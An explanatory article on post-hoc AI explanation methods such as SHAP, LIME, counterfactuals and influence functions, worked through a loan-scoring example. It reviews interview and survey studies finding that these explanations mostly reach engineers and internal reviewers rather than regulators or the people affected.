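# Why post-hoc explanations of AI decisions have served engineers more than regulators, auditors and affected people

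## What are post-hoc explanations, and what does accountability require of them?

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a machine learning model's output that a separate method produces after training, without changing the model. Organisations use such models to help decide who gets a loan, a university place or a job interview. Many of the models are too complicated for anyone to read, because a neural network or a large collection of decision trees turns facts about a person into a score using thousands or millions of learned numbers. From 2016 onwards, researchers released software that gives a short account of any such score, and the best-known tools are LIME and SHAP. Advocates of explanation intended it to help the people who build a model check it for faults, and to help the people it affects, regulators and courts hold the organisation behind it to account.

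This double purpose predates the tools, and *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (Preece, Harborne and colleagues, 2018) traces it to the expert systems of the late 1970s and 1980s, which reasoned with hand-written rules. Their builders wanted explanations both to test the systems and to win users' trust. The programs could print the steps of their reasoning, but developers often found this output hard to interpret, and end-users understood almost none of it.

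### Local explanations and interpretable models

LIME, SHAP and related methods mostly give local explanations, which explain a single prediction. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) describes a local method as one that takes a model *f* and a single case *x*₀ and returns an explanation of *f* at *x*₀. A global explanation describes the model as a whole. The two can differ, because an input that decides one applicant's case may hardly matter across all applicants, and vice versa.

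A person can read an interpretable model's decision rule directly, so no second method is needed to explain it. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives an example from American criminal justice. COMPAS, a proprietary score that courts use in bail and parole decisions, draws on more than 130 factors. A model of three if-then rules, using only age and the number of past crimes, predicts rearrest about as well as COMPAS does.

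Rudin's case against post-hoc explanation is based on faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes. An explanation that matched the model perfectly would be the model, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. It may even use inputs that the model never uses. For example, a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history will give predictions that correlate with race, so a second model could imitate it fairly accurately with a rule about race.

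This argument applies most strongly to explanations designed to imitate the model. A statement such as "with a higher income this applicant would have passed" gives a single fact about the model. It can be exactly true, and anyone able to run the model can check it, but it is weak as an explanation because it leaves so much out.

Post-hoc methods appeal to organisations because they work on any model, so an organisation can get explanations without switching to a less accurate model. Rudin argues that interpretable models usually sacrifice little accuracy, at least on tables of meaningful facts like those in a credit file. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, competing algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, and interpretable results helped the team find errors in the data.

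### Four methods and one loan applicant

Suppose a lender scores people on two facts. Everyone starts at 20 points, a high income adds 40, a clean repayment record adds another 40, and the lender approves anyone who reaches 60. One applicant has neither, scores 20 and gets a refusal. The rule is simple enough to understand without software so that the reader can check each explanation against it.

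SHAP is a feature attribution method, which means it scores each input's contribution to a prediction. It uses the Shapley value from game theory, a way of dividing the proceeds of a joint effort among the players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the inputs as players and divide among them the gap between the prediction being explained and an average prediction. The average requires a reference group. If that group is all applicants, of whom 75% have a high income and 50% a clean record, the average score is 20 + 0.75 × 40 + 0.5 × 40 = 70, so the refused applicant is 50 points below average.

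To divide those 50 points, the method reveals the applicant's facts one at a time and watches the expected score move.

| Facts fixed at the applicant's values | Average score, other facts varying as in the reference group |
|---|---|
| None | 70 |
| Income only | 40 |
| Record only | 50 |
| Both | 20 |

Revealing income first moves the score from 70 to 40. Revealing it second, after the record, moves the score from 50 to 20. Either way income accounts for −30, and the same steps give −20 for the record. The general formula averages such steps over every possible order:

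$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here *F* is the set of all inputs, *S* is a set of inputs already revealed, and *v*(*S*) is the average score with those inputs fixed, as in the table's right-hand column. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before input *i*. For a rule that adds up weighted inputs, the formula simplifies to the input's weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average, which gives 40 × (0 − 0.75) = −30 and 40 × (0 − 0.5) = −20.

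Two things about these numbers are easy to misread. Income gets the larger figure even though both facts carry the same weight of 40 in the lender's rule; the difference arises only because more of the other applicants have a high income. And undoing the −30 seems to lift the applicant to 50, still short of approval, when in fact a high income would add the full 40 and bring the score to 60. (The income figure would not stop at zero. It would rise to +10, because the applicant would now be above average on that input.)

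Averaging over orders matters when inputs interact. When the method is applied to the yes-or-no decision instead of the score, it starts from the reference group's approval rate, which is 87.5% if income and record are unrelated among applicants. Learning of the low income first cuts the expected approval rate to 50%, a drop of 37.5 points, but learning of it after the bad record cuts the rate from 75% to zero. The Shapley value for income is the mean of these two changes, about −56 points, and the value for the record is about −31.

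Lundberg and Lee prove that only one set of additive scores meets three conditions: the scores and the average sum to the prediction, a missing input scores zero, and an input's score never falls when a change to the model makes that input count for more. This is an advantage over ad hoc scoring, but the proof assumes a way of filling in the facts the method has not yet revealed. Günther and colleagues describe two common ways to fill them in. The interventional version lets the hidden facts vary as they do across the whole reference group, as in the table. The observational version lets them vary as they do among people who share the facts already revealed, so if applicants with low incomes also tended to have poor records, the score for income would include part of the effect of the record. Calculating the scores exactly also requires going through every subset of inputs, and the number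 of subsets doubles with each added input, so in practice the software estimates the scores.

LIME takes a different route to feature attribution. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, start from the case in question and generate a large number of altered copies, 5,000 in one of their examples. The software runs every copy through the model, weights the results so that copies close to the original count for more, and fits a simple model to them, usually a weighted sum of a handful of inputs. The coefficients of that simple model are the explanation. Formally, LIME looks for

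$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G} \; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

where *g* is the simple model, 𝓛 measures how badly it fits the real model *f* in the neighbourhood *π* around the case, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. With a rule as simple as the lender's, LIME recovers the rule's own weights, 40 and 40. So for the same applicant and the same rule, SHAP returns unequal figures and LIME equal ones, and neither has made a mistake. SHAP compares the applicant with other people, while LIME describes how the score responds to changes near this applicant. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that where a model bends sharply even close to the case, there may be no faithful simple explanation for LIME to find.

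A counterfactual explanation drops the scores altogether. It is a statement of a small change to the inputs that would have changed the decision, and Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, illustrate it with someone who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 and would have got it on £45,000. Finding one is a minimisation problem:

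$$\arg\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda} \; \lambda\,\bigl(f(x') - y'\bigr)^2 + d(x, x')$$

The first term penalises a candidate *x*′ whose score misses the target *y*′, and the second penalises distance from the real applicant *x*. The software gradually raises λ until the score is close enough to the target. To measure distance, Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each input by how much that input typically varies, then adding up the results, because this tends to produce answers that alter only a few inputs.

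The refused applicant has two such answers, because a high income alone gives 60 and so does a clean record alone. If distance means the number of facts changed, the two are equally close, and there is no mathematical basis for choosing between them. Wachter and colleagues see this as a reason to offer several counterfactuals, since the useful one depends on what the person can change. Counterfactuals can also expose a problem with the model. The researchers trained a small neural network to predict law students' grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam. For both Black students among their five examples, the counterfactual that raised the predicted grade to average changed the student's race as well as the exam score.

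The last of the four methods looks past the model to the data behind it. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, ask how a prediction would have differed if one training example had been absent. The direct way to find out is to delete the example and train again, which is hopelessly slow when there are many thousands of examples. Influence functions estimate the answer from the finished model:

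$$\mathcal{I}(z, t) = -\,g_t^{\top} H^{-1} g_z$$

Here *z* is the training example and *t* is the case in question. Each *g* is a gradient, which measures how the error on *z* or *t* changes as the model's learned numbers change. The right-hand factor is the pull that *z* exerts on those numbers. The matrix *H* in the middle measures how firmly the rest of the data hold them in place, and the left-hand factor converts the resulting shift into a change in the error on *t*. Koh and Liang tested the estimate on a simple classifier of handwritten digits by removing each of the 500 most influential examples in turn and retraining. The predicted and actual changes matched closely.

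If the lender had learned its weights from past loans, the method would list the earlier borrowers whose repayments or defaults most affected this applicant's score. Showing the applicant that list would disclose other customers' records. Computing it requires the training data and the model's internals, whereas LIME and a basic counterfactual search require only the ability to run the model, and SHAP requires that plus a reference group.

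### Accountability as a relation

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007), an article about European Union governance, gives the political-science definition of accountability that researchers on algorithms borrow most often. It defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

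In an accountability relation, the actor first informs the forum, the forum then questions the actor, and finally the forum passes judgement. The consequences can include fines, court orders or bad publicity, and the forum need not impose them itself. An ombudsman who can only expose and recommend may still count as a forum if somebody else can act on the findings. Bovens insists that consequences be possible, because otherwise the actor is only volunteering information. Transparency also falls short of accountability, because an organisation can publish a great deal without any particular body having to examine it.

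*Accountability* in this sense can exist inside a company, as when a risk committee questions a modelling team. External accountability requires a forum outside the company. In the loan case, the lender is the actor, and the forum might be a financial regulator, a court or an ombudsman. The applicant's place is less settled. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) adds the public as a third party to Bovens's pair of actor and forum, with courts often settling disputes over harm. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) goes further and treats almost anyone wrongfully harmed as a member of the forum, with the power to demand explanations. *Accountability Capture* (2025), a paper on record-keeping, still starts from the basic model.

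The outputs of the four methods provide only a small part of what this definition requires. The lender must account for its conduct, which includes choosing income as a criterion, setting the threshold at 60, checking (or not checking) that repayment records are accurate, and refusing this person. The figures −30 and −20 describe how a formula behaves. They can help at the informing stage and might prompt a good question at the next, but they don't justify the lender's conduct or give the applicant anyone to question. An explanation tool can supply material for accountability where the relation already exists, but it cannot create an obligation to answer or impose consequences.

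### What each audience needs to find out

The usefulness of that material depends on who receives it. Engineers want to know whether the model works and, if not, where it fails. A typical fault is leakage, where the training data contain a clue that will be missing or meaningless in real use. Ribeiro and colleagues cite a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number correlated strongly with the diagnosis. This is very hard to spot from accuracy figures but easy to spot once an explanation lists the ID number among the reasons for a prediction. A rough explanation is enough for an engineer, because the next step is to test the suspicion on the model itself.

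Internal validators are the risk and legal staff who review a model before and after launch. According to *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2020), reviewers at financial firms want to know whether the model's design is sound, whether it stays stable in use, and whether its predictions match what later happens. They also want to know how much the output changes when an input changes slightly, since a large change suggests an unstable model. Most of these questions concern the whole model, so a local explanation can illustrate them but not settle them.

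An external auditor has to reconstruct decisions that someone else has already made. *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) sorts the people around a system into six roles and calls this one the examiner. According to the paper, the system must have stored its past decisions with their explanations, or be able to regenerate explanations identical to the originals. If the examiner wants to try "what if" variations, the system must also respond as it would have when it made the original decision, which can take a lot of resources if the model keeps learning from new data. Explanation methods don't provide the records and access that much of this work requires.

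Regulators need to know whether the organisation follows the rules across all its decisions. In the loan case, that might mean checking whether the 40 points for income shut out some legally protected group, and the explanation of one refusal doesn't show this. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017), written by a working group of lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists, reviews what the law requires of human decision-makers. It concludes that an explanation should answer at least one of three questions: what the main factors were, whether changing a certain factor would have changed the decision, and why two similar-looking cases came out differently. SHAP and LIME address the first question, and counterfactuals address the second. Answering the third requires a second case for comparison, and an outsider usually has only one.

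Wachter and colleagues name three aims of explanations for affected people: to understand the decision, to contest it, and to learn what would bring a better result next time. Contesting is the most demanding, because an applicant whose lender has wrongly recorded a missed payment needs to see the record as well as its score of −20, and needs someone with the power to correct it. What the law requires organisations to tell affected people is a separate matter. Tomsett and colleagues point out that applicants' interests can also conflict with the lender's, because an applicant who understands the score well may be able to game it.

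Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, match methods to audiences on this basis. They assign LIME and SHAP to developers and validators (a group in which they include auditors), and counterfactuals to validators, affected people and those who act on a model's output, such as doctors and bankers. They based these matches on their judgement of earlier literature and did not test them on real recipients, but by matching methods to audiences they concede that no single method suits everyone.

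The early papers were more hopeful that explanations could serve many audiences. Ribeiro and colleagues offered a way to explain any classifier's predictions to readers including doctors, machine learning practitioners and non-experts. Koh and Liang opened with the prospect of better models, new science and explanations for the people affected by decisions. Preece and colleagues recognised that audiences differ, but still imagined one composite "explanation object" holding traces of the model's workings for developers, reasons for users and assurances for those concerned with fairness. Each recipient would unpack the part they needed. By contrast, *GFGE* (2026), which attempts a common framework for explanation methods, starts from the position that neither a readable model nor a plausible post-hoc explanation automatically meets the recipient's need. Bhatt and colleagues had already found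 in 2020, by interviewing people at organisations using the tools, that the usual recipient was an engineer.

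## What did the first study of deployed explanation tools find?

Bhatt and colleagues did their interviews in 2019, when researchers had published many explanation methods but very little about who used them. They believed theirs was the first study of how organisations use explanation tools in practice. Researchers still rely on it. For example, *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (2026), an interview study of engineers who build news recommenders, cites it for the claim that engineers mainly use the tools for debugging and model development.

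The researchers spoke to roughly fifty people at about thirty organisations in two sets of interviews. The first set consisted of about twenty hour-long interviews with data scientists at technology and finance companies whose teams did not yet use the tools. Fiddler Labs, a start-up that sells explanation software, led these interviews, which covered how the teams built models, what gave them trouble and whether they thought explanations would help.

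The findings on actual use come from the second set of interviews, with about thirty people at some twenty organisations. Most of the organisations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include technology companies, civil society groups and universities. About half of the interviewees were research scientists or engineers and a third were executives. The rest were professors, who discussed their consulting for industry. The interviewers asked which kinds of explanation the organisation used, who saw them and in what context.

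Most of the data scientists in the first set of interviews struggled to debug models that did badly on certain inputs. One of them, who had 60 inputs to manage, wondered whether five would do just as well. Several wanted a warning when the data coming into a live model drifted away from the data it had learned from. Companies also hoped to meet needs other than those of engineers. Data scientists in finance needed material for the internal audits that bank supervision rules require. One company wanted to give customers reasons for its underwriting decisions, and another wanted help answering complaints.

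### Who received the explanations

Among the organisations that used the tools, feature attribution was by far the most common technique, and Shapley values were its most common form. Machine learning engineers and research scientists received the explanations most often, followed by domain experts such as loan officers and content moderators. Executives mattered mainly because they pressed for explanations. One research scientist felt that "higher-ups" had pushed hard for them, and Bhatt and colleagues add that providing them sometimes became a formality.

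No interviewee reported deploying a global method, although some were studying such methods in research settings. Bhatt and colleagues were not searching hard for global methods. They had chosen to concentrate on local explanations because an explanation of a single prediction seemed most relevant to the person it concerns. Even so, the finding is disappointing for any regulator who hoped to benefit from these tools, because regulators mostly ask about the pattern across all decisions.

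The published study lists eight use cases, which the researchers selected from those they had heard about.

| Field | Task of the model | Type of explanation | Recipient | How the organisation judged the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | Predict loan repayment | Feature attribution | Loan officers | Whether the scores add up to the prediction |
| Insurance | Assess risk | Feature attribution | Risk analysts | Whether the scores add up to the prediction |
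| Content moderation | Find malicious reviews | Feature attribution | Content moderators | Whether the scores add up to the prediction |
| Finance | Distribute cash | Feature attribution | Engineers | How much the scores move when the input changes slightly |
| Facial recognition | Detect smiles | Feature attribution | Engineers | Faithfulness |
| Content moderation | Judge the sentiment of posts | Feature attribution | Quality-assurance engineers | Size of a change to the input |
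| Healthcare | Medicare access | Counterfactual | Engineers | Size of a change to the input |
| Content moderation | Detect objects in images | Smallest change that fools the model | Quality-assurance engineers | Size of a change to the input |

Engineers received the explanation in five cases and domain experts in three. The list includes no affected people or regulators. Every entry in the last column is a mathematical property of the explanation, so an organisation could score well on any of them without finding out whether the recipient understood the explanation.

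The engineers' majority on this list, however, depends on the two cases with quality-assurance engineers. In those cases, the teams were testing how easily someone could fool a moderation model, and Bhatt and colleagues themselves say that this work has more to do with protecting the system than with transparency. Without those two cases, the count is three to three, and the poster that Bhatt and colleagues made for the study lists only the remaining six. Outsiders are absent from both lists.

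In the abstract, Bhatt and colleagues state their main finding that most deployments are not for end users affected by the model. In the body of the paper, they define an end user as someone who consumes the model's output or makes a decision with it. By that definition, a loan officer is an end user and the applicant may not be. The finding holds if "end users" means affected people, but it would be wrong to conclude that only engineers saw explanations.

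### How far the explanations travelled

The credit case is the clearest example of explanations stopping with internal reviewers. A firm that Bhatt and colleagues call Organisation A helps financial institutions explain their credit-risk models. The institution's data scientists first train a model to the accuracy they want. Risk analysts then stress-test it and review its Shapley values before loan officers start using the model. The analysts check whether the model relies on the same facts a human would use for the same task.

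Loan officers could also see the explanations, and customer support staff could use them to answer people who asked about a decision. Staff could tell an applicant, for example, that 55% of the decision came from their age, and whether age counted for or against them. But Organisation A did not show applicants the explanations directly, though it said it hoped to eventually. Applicants therefore had to know enough to ask, and then depended on what support staff chose to tell them.

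The refused applicant in the earlier example, with Shapley values of −30 for income and −20 for the repayment record, would see percentages of 60% and 40%, both counting against approval. These percentages leave out the score of 20, the threshold of 60, and the fact that either a high income or a clean record would have been enough on its own for approval. A risk analyst reading the same percentages can look up all of this missing information.

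Organisation A had also tried LIME, but preferred Shapley values because LIME's explanations often clashed with human intuition. Other researchers have traced LIME's instability partly to its use of a random sample of altered copies of the case. There may well have been good technical reasons to drop LIME, but agreement with intuition is a risky way to choose a method. When an explanation is surprising, intuition alone can't show whether the explanation is bad or accurately describes a bad model.

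Organisation B, which analyses video of people driving, found a fault of this second kind. Its engineers used heatmaps, a form of feature attribution that highlights the parts of an image that most affected the output. The heatmaps for the smile detector highlighted the mouth, as the engineers expected. But so did the heatmaps for a cheek-raise detector, which they had trained on the same videos with different labels. People tend to raise their cheeks when they smile, so the model could get good results by using the mouth instead of the cheeks. An accuracy figure might never have revealed this, because the shortcut works on any video where the two movements occur together.

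The heatmaps were useful because the engineers already knew which part of the face a cheek-raise detector should rely on. They could also change the system in response to what they found. For drowsiness, the company moved partway towards an interpretable model by building one complex model for each warning sign, such as closed eyes or yawning, and feeding the results into a simple model. This made it obvious which signs had led to the final prediction.

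The method did not scale, though. An engineer can look through the heatmaps for one video, but Organisation B had 100 million frames, and averaging heatmaps across them produces nothing meaningful because the same pixel shows a mouth in one frame and a window in the next. Shapley values for a table of loan data can be averaged more sensibly because the income column always contains income, and Organisation A was planning to do this for its risk analysts. A folder of individual heatmaps would have been little help to an outside auditor who wanted to know how often the detector went wrong, and the drivers saw none of the heatmaps.

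Two other organisations started out with affected people in mind. Organisation C worked on applications for Medicare, the American public health insurance programme, and wanted to flag errors in a person's application and explain how to correct them. It used counterfactuals, which seem well suited to that purpose, but the recipients in the list of use cases are engineers. They could compare candidate models by the distance from a case to its nearest counterfactual, which indicates how easily a small change could flip the model's decision. The method could also suggest changes that were not feasible for applicants, and the team hoped to use the training data to rule these out.

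Organisation F, an insurer, wanted to show drivers how it priced similar drivers. It tried using influence functions to find the past drivers who had most affected each prediction. More than half of the organisations in the study favoured influence functions for this kind of question, but only one had deployed them. The first difficulty was that Organisation F found the calculation too slow to use with customers. The calculation involves the matrix *H*, which has a row and a column for every number the model has learned.

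The answers were slow to arrive, but the bigger problem was that they were unhelpful. Many of the most influential past drivers were outliers who affected everyone's prediction but resembled nobody. One factor in the formula given earlier, the pull of the training example, tends to be large when the model fits that example badly. This factor is the same for every customer, so a sufficiently unusual driver can rank near the top of every list. A list of outliers is useful to a data scientist cleaning up a dataset, but a customer who asked why their premium had gone up would have received the records of strangers they had nothing in common with.

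### The obstacles that interviewees named

Most of these organisations said they wanted to explain predictions to end users one day, and the interviewees gave several reasons why they had not. One of the main reasons was spurious correlation, as with the cheeks and the mouth. Organisations generally judged an explanation by whether domain experts would accept it. The tools often produced explanations that an expert would reject, so some organisations had a person check each one before a user saw it.

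This precaution makes sense for quality, but it may weaken accountability. If the model relies on a meaningless pattern, an expert reviewer is most likely to hold back the explanation that exposes it, which is the one an applicant would most want for a complaint.

A related complaint was that explanations lack causal meaning. A feature attribution describes how the model's output depends on an input, which can differ from how the world works. Raising the number in the income field may raise a credit score without making the person more likely to repay. One chief scientist called causal factors "the holy grail of explainability", and many organisations said they would gladly use causal explanations if somebody could supply them. An explanation without causal content is still useful to an engineer who wants to know what the model has learned, but it is a much worse basis for advising a customer.

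Delays and privacy concerns also hinder outsiders more than insiders. A debugging team can leave a slow calculation running overnight, but a customer on a website expects an answer at once. Three organisations raised privacy concerns because explanations can leak information about the model or the people in its training data. Engineers often already have access to the model and that data.

Finally, many organisations had not decided what they wanted an explanation for. Bhatt and colleagues propose that they first identify the recipients, then ask them what they would need to understand, trust or contest a prediction, and only then decide the explanation's purpose. The lack of a clear purpose suggests that some organisations had installed the tools because they were available, and in that situation the person who installs the software easily becomes its main user.

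In their conclusion, Bhatt and colleagues list the obstacles as the need for expert review, spurious correlations, missing causal intuition and delay. They don't mention fear of lawsuits or reluctance to give customers grounds for a complaint. Such motives may have been absent, or the interviewees may not have mentioned them. They were mostly describing their own employers, some of them under a promise of anonymity, and a technical obstacle is easier to admit than an unwillingness to answer questions.

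### How much weight the study can bear

The study used a convenience sample, drawn largely from members of the organisation that ran the project. This probably skews the results in two directions. Companies that join a body devoted to responsible AI are likely to be keener on openness than most, so it is significant that even they kept explanations in-house. But half of the interviewees were scientists or engineers, who know most about their own work. Interviews with the same companies' complaints departments might have turned up more explanations going to customers.

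The numbers are also imprecise. The second set of interviews included "roughly thirty people" according to the paper and "over thirty" according to the poster, but this difference hardly matters. A bigger problem is that Bhatt and colleagues refer to "the majority of deployments" without giving the total number or the share that served each audience. The eight cases they list can't supply these figures, because the researchers picked them as examples. "Mostly engineers" is best read as the strong impression of people who had done many interviews, and it would be a mistake to attach a percentage to it.

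The interviewee groups that Bhatt and colleagues describe do not include regulators, loan applicants or patients. The non-profit third of the second set included civil society organisations and think tanks, but the questions were about each organisation's own use of explanations. The study is therefore good evidence of how organisations used the tools, but weak evidence of what outsiders received or would have found useful. For example, a research scientist at a bank might never have heard about it if an examiner had asked for Shapley values during an inspection.

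Some of the researchers also worked for companies with a commercial interest. Ankur Taly was at Fiddler Labs, which, in a 2019 funding announcement, promoted its "Explainable AI Engine" as a way for anyone affected by AI to understand why it made a decision. Joydeep Ghosh was at CognitiveScale, whose product Certifai builds on a counterfactual method that Ghosh had developed with Shubham Sharma, another co-author of the study. Organisation C used a faster version of the same method. The paper *Certifai*, by Henderson, Sharma and colleagues, names "a model developer" as the product's intended user, who can then pass the results on to others, including people affected by the model's decisions.

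These interests give some reason to discount the first set of interviews, in which a vendor asked potential customers about problems that its product might solve. They are less of a worry for the main finding, since a company that advertises explanations for everyone gains little from a report that hardly anyone outside the building gets them. (A vendor could, admittedly, live quite happily with the conclusion that the field needs better tools.)

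Partnership on AI's *Explainable AI in Practice Falls Short of Transparency Goals* goes further than the interviews support when it says that explanation in its current state "best serves as an internal resource for engineers and developers". The interviews showed that engineers were the usual recipients and that several attempts to reach other people had run into trouble, but they did not test how well explanations served engineers compared with anyone else. Bhatt's doctoral thesis, *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), is more careful, saying that engineers increasingly test models with these methods while there is "limited adoption" for the benefit of external stakeholders. Whether the pattern extends beyond this sample is a question for later surveys, such as the one in *Position* (2026).

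### What the follow-up workshop added

The Partnership on AI followed the interviews with a one-day workshop on the people the tools were not reaching. According to ICAAD, a human rights group that sent its AI policy adviser, the workshop took place in New York on 13 February 2020. *Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders* (Bhatt, Andrus and colleagues, 2020) reports that 33 people from five countries took part: 15 developers of machine learning systems, nine policymakers, six legal experts and three designers. This was a better mix than in the interviews, but there was still no separate group for people affected by the decisions.

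Participants first met in mixed groups to agree on what explanation means, then split up to discuss finance, healthcare, media and social services. The paper opens by stating that explainable machine learning does not currently serve transparency for outsiders, but it cites the interview study for this, so the statement should not count as a second, independent finding. The workshop itself contributed expert opinions about the obstacles to this transparency.

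One policymaker found the technical community's definition of explanation "unsettling" because it was all about exposing the insides of a model, with no clear objective. The group's own definitions nearly always included the setting and the person who needs the explanation. Participants wanted developers to involve affected groups while designing explanations and to test the results on real people. They had reason to distrust purely mathematical tests, because a reader who sees an explanation of why an article is inaccurate may hold the original belief more strongly, and nobody could detect that from the scores alone.

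An explanation can also reach outsiders and help only some of them. Participants imagined a tool that screens applications to rent a flat and tells people why it turned them down. Brokers and experienced applicants would learn how to improve their next application, while applicants already at a disadvantage might keep being rejected. One participant suggested simpler models whose explanations people can act on. The example is hypothetical, and Bhatt, Andrus and colleagues acknowledge that finding out how different groups respond would require designing and evaluating systems with them.

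Insiders also had problems with explanation tools. One participant said that data scientists know about the tools but are "clueless about how to use" them. Another, from a financial institution, said that data scientists don't ask for training because they will turn to explanation only when they have to, or when they know someone will raise it with them. That remark fits the accountability relation rather well, since it suggests that demand for an explanation rises when somebody is in a position to ask for one. A third participant doubted whether anyone could trust a post-hoc explanation to reflect what happens inside the model.

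Several participants cared less about the explanation than about what its recipient could do next. At one organisation, language models confused Paris Hilton with Hilton hotels and the city of Paris, and the data scientists had no procedure for exposing and correcting such errors. A participant from a civil society organisation said that government officials who check whether farmers are following the rules grow sceptical of a model if they cannot override its prediction for a particular farmer, no matter how much of its reasoning they can see. Bhatt, Andrus and colleagues recommend models that the people using them can question and correct. The proposal for real-time feedback covered the officials, but the farmers would need a similar power.

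## Has the pattern held since 2020?

The later study most similar to the 2019 interviews is a survey that Michal Moshkovitz and colleagues published in 2026. It appears in *Position*, a paper arguing that researchers should settle what explanations are for before inventing more ways to produce them. All 34 respondents had direct experience of post-hoc methods. Each described a recent project and could name several goals and audiences for its explanations.

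| Question | Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Intended goal | Understanding patterns in data | 58.8% |
| Intended goal | Enhancing trust | 58.8% |
| Intended goal | Debugging and improving the model | 52.9% |
| Intended goal | Complying with regulations | 8.8% |
| Intended audience | Machine learning researchers and practitioners | 61.8% |
| Intended audience | Experts in the field where the model is used | 50.0% |
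| Intended audience | Non-experts | 29.4% |

Machine learning people were again the most common audience, and feature attribution, at 70.6%, was again the most common technique. But debugging came slightly behind understanding data and building trust. Ten people had non-experts in mind, more than the 2020 study would suggest, but only three were trying to comply with regulations.

The two studies asked different questions, however. Bhatt and colleagues asked who received the explanations that organisations had deployed, while Moshkovitz and colleagues asked individuals who their explanations were meant for. The published answers have no separate category for affected people or regulators, so "non-experts" could mean loan applicants or untrained staff. The samples also differ. Of the 34 respondents to Moshkovitz and colleagues, 24 worked in universities and only six in industry. University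 projects often have no customers or regulator to satisfy, so the 8.8% figure is very weak evidence of how often banks or insurers use explanations for compliance.

In the survey, fifteen respondents (44.1%) did not know how to check an explanation's quality, and the same number had trouble understanding the results or explaining them to end users. Respondents who did check most often compared the explanation with expert knowledge. Twelve used a quantitative measure and four ran a user study. Eight had not evaluated correctness, and five of those assumed the explanations were right because they matched expectations. The same risky habit led Organisation A to prefer Shapley values to LIME.

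Researchers who invent explanation methods rarely test them on people. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to classify the claims in 617 papers on explanation from three leading machine learning conferences. About 56% of the papers reported a test of faithfulness, but only 11% reported a user study. Practitioners therefore have little published evidence on whether customers will understand a method's output.

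Even so, 76.5% of respondents said the methods had helped them significantly or moderately, and only one said they had not helped at all. This is hard to reconcile with the abstract of *Position*, which states that explanations "rarely influence real-world workflows". Moshkovitz and colleagues warn that people who found explanations useful may have been keener to take part, and that earlier research found practitioners were enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood. Both warnings are fair, but the respondents were also rating progress towards their own goals, and a tool can help them with those goals without being of any use to an outsider.

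### The reasons practitioners give

The word "trust" in the survey does not specify whose trust the respondents wanted. For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), Dhaini, Müller and colleagues got fuller answers by interviewing 15 people who work on text-processing software, ten in industry and five in universities. The interviews, held between December 2023 and September 2024, covered why people wanted explanations, which methods they used and whether those methods were good enough.

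Thirteen of the 15 gave a reason that Dhaini and colleagues classify as justification, such as winning users' trust or understanding why a model made a prediction. At least four mentioned debugging, and one mentioned compliance with regulations. Taken at face value, these counts put justification first and debugging second, the reverse of the order in 2020.

The change is smaller than it looks, because the reasons organisations give for wanting explanations don't show who reads them. The organisations in the 2020 study also hoped to explain predictions to end users one day. "Justification" is also a broad term. One data scientist at a consultancy, whose clients were afraid of opaque models, wanted explanations to "reassure the clients" and remove an obstacle to using the models. That justification is aimed at a buyer, who can walk away from the deal, unlike the person the model later scores.

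These 15 practitioners used familiar methods. Eight had used SHAP and seven had used LIME, on tasks such as detecting hate speech and matching CVs to jobs. Eleven said the methods were insufficient for their goals. One problem they described was that an explanation they found meaningful could be unclear to project partners or clients. So although the stated aim had moved towards explaining decisions to other people, practitioners still found this difficult.

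Dhaini and colleagues approached 94 experts and looked for candidates with a background in explanation methods, so their sample probably leans towards people who take the subject seriously. If anything, this makes the low satisfaction more striking. It also means the interviews can't show how many text-processing teams use explanation tools.

### Engineers in factories and newsrooms

Evidence about daily practice in manufacturing is closer to the 2020 finding. For *The Thousand Faces of Explainable AI Along the Machine Learning Life Cycle* (2023), Decker, Gross and colleagues interviewed 36 people at Siemens, start-ups, technical associations and research institutes. Data scientists were the largest group, but the sample also included managers, sales staff, safety engineers and two certification engineers. Data scientists who favoured explanation tools already used them extensively to debug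 models and trace errors. Others doubted that the tools would work on complex models, and relied on performance figures and tests that compare inputs with outputs.

Interviewees agreed that industrial projects also depend on domain experts, who know what the data mean, and many thought explanations helped engineers and experts talk to each other. The explanations had to be in terms the experts already used. For example, a model might learn from raw sensor readings over time, while the expert thinks about the same machine in terms of frequencies.

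Interviewees were mostly predicting whether people who check systems from outside would use explanations. Some expected certification bodies to test a model on hidden data and ignore its internal workings. Others expected these bodies to use explanation tools themselves or to require developers to understand their models in depth. Nearly everyone agreed that current standards were missing, bad or too lax. Decker and colleagues also found that safety engineers, who would seem to be natural users of the tools, generally did not know about them. One of the interviewers' prepared hypotheses was that explanations can support audits, so their questions may account for some of the optimism about audits.

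One finding was that data scientists tended to dislike taking responsibility for their models because they found them hard to test. Several interviewees thought explanations could relieve part of this burden by exposing weak points. This is a sensible use of explanations inside a company, but it does not help anyone outside decide who is to blame.

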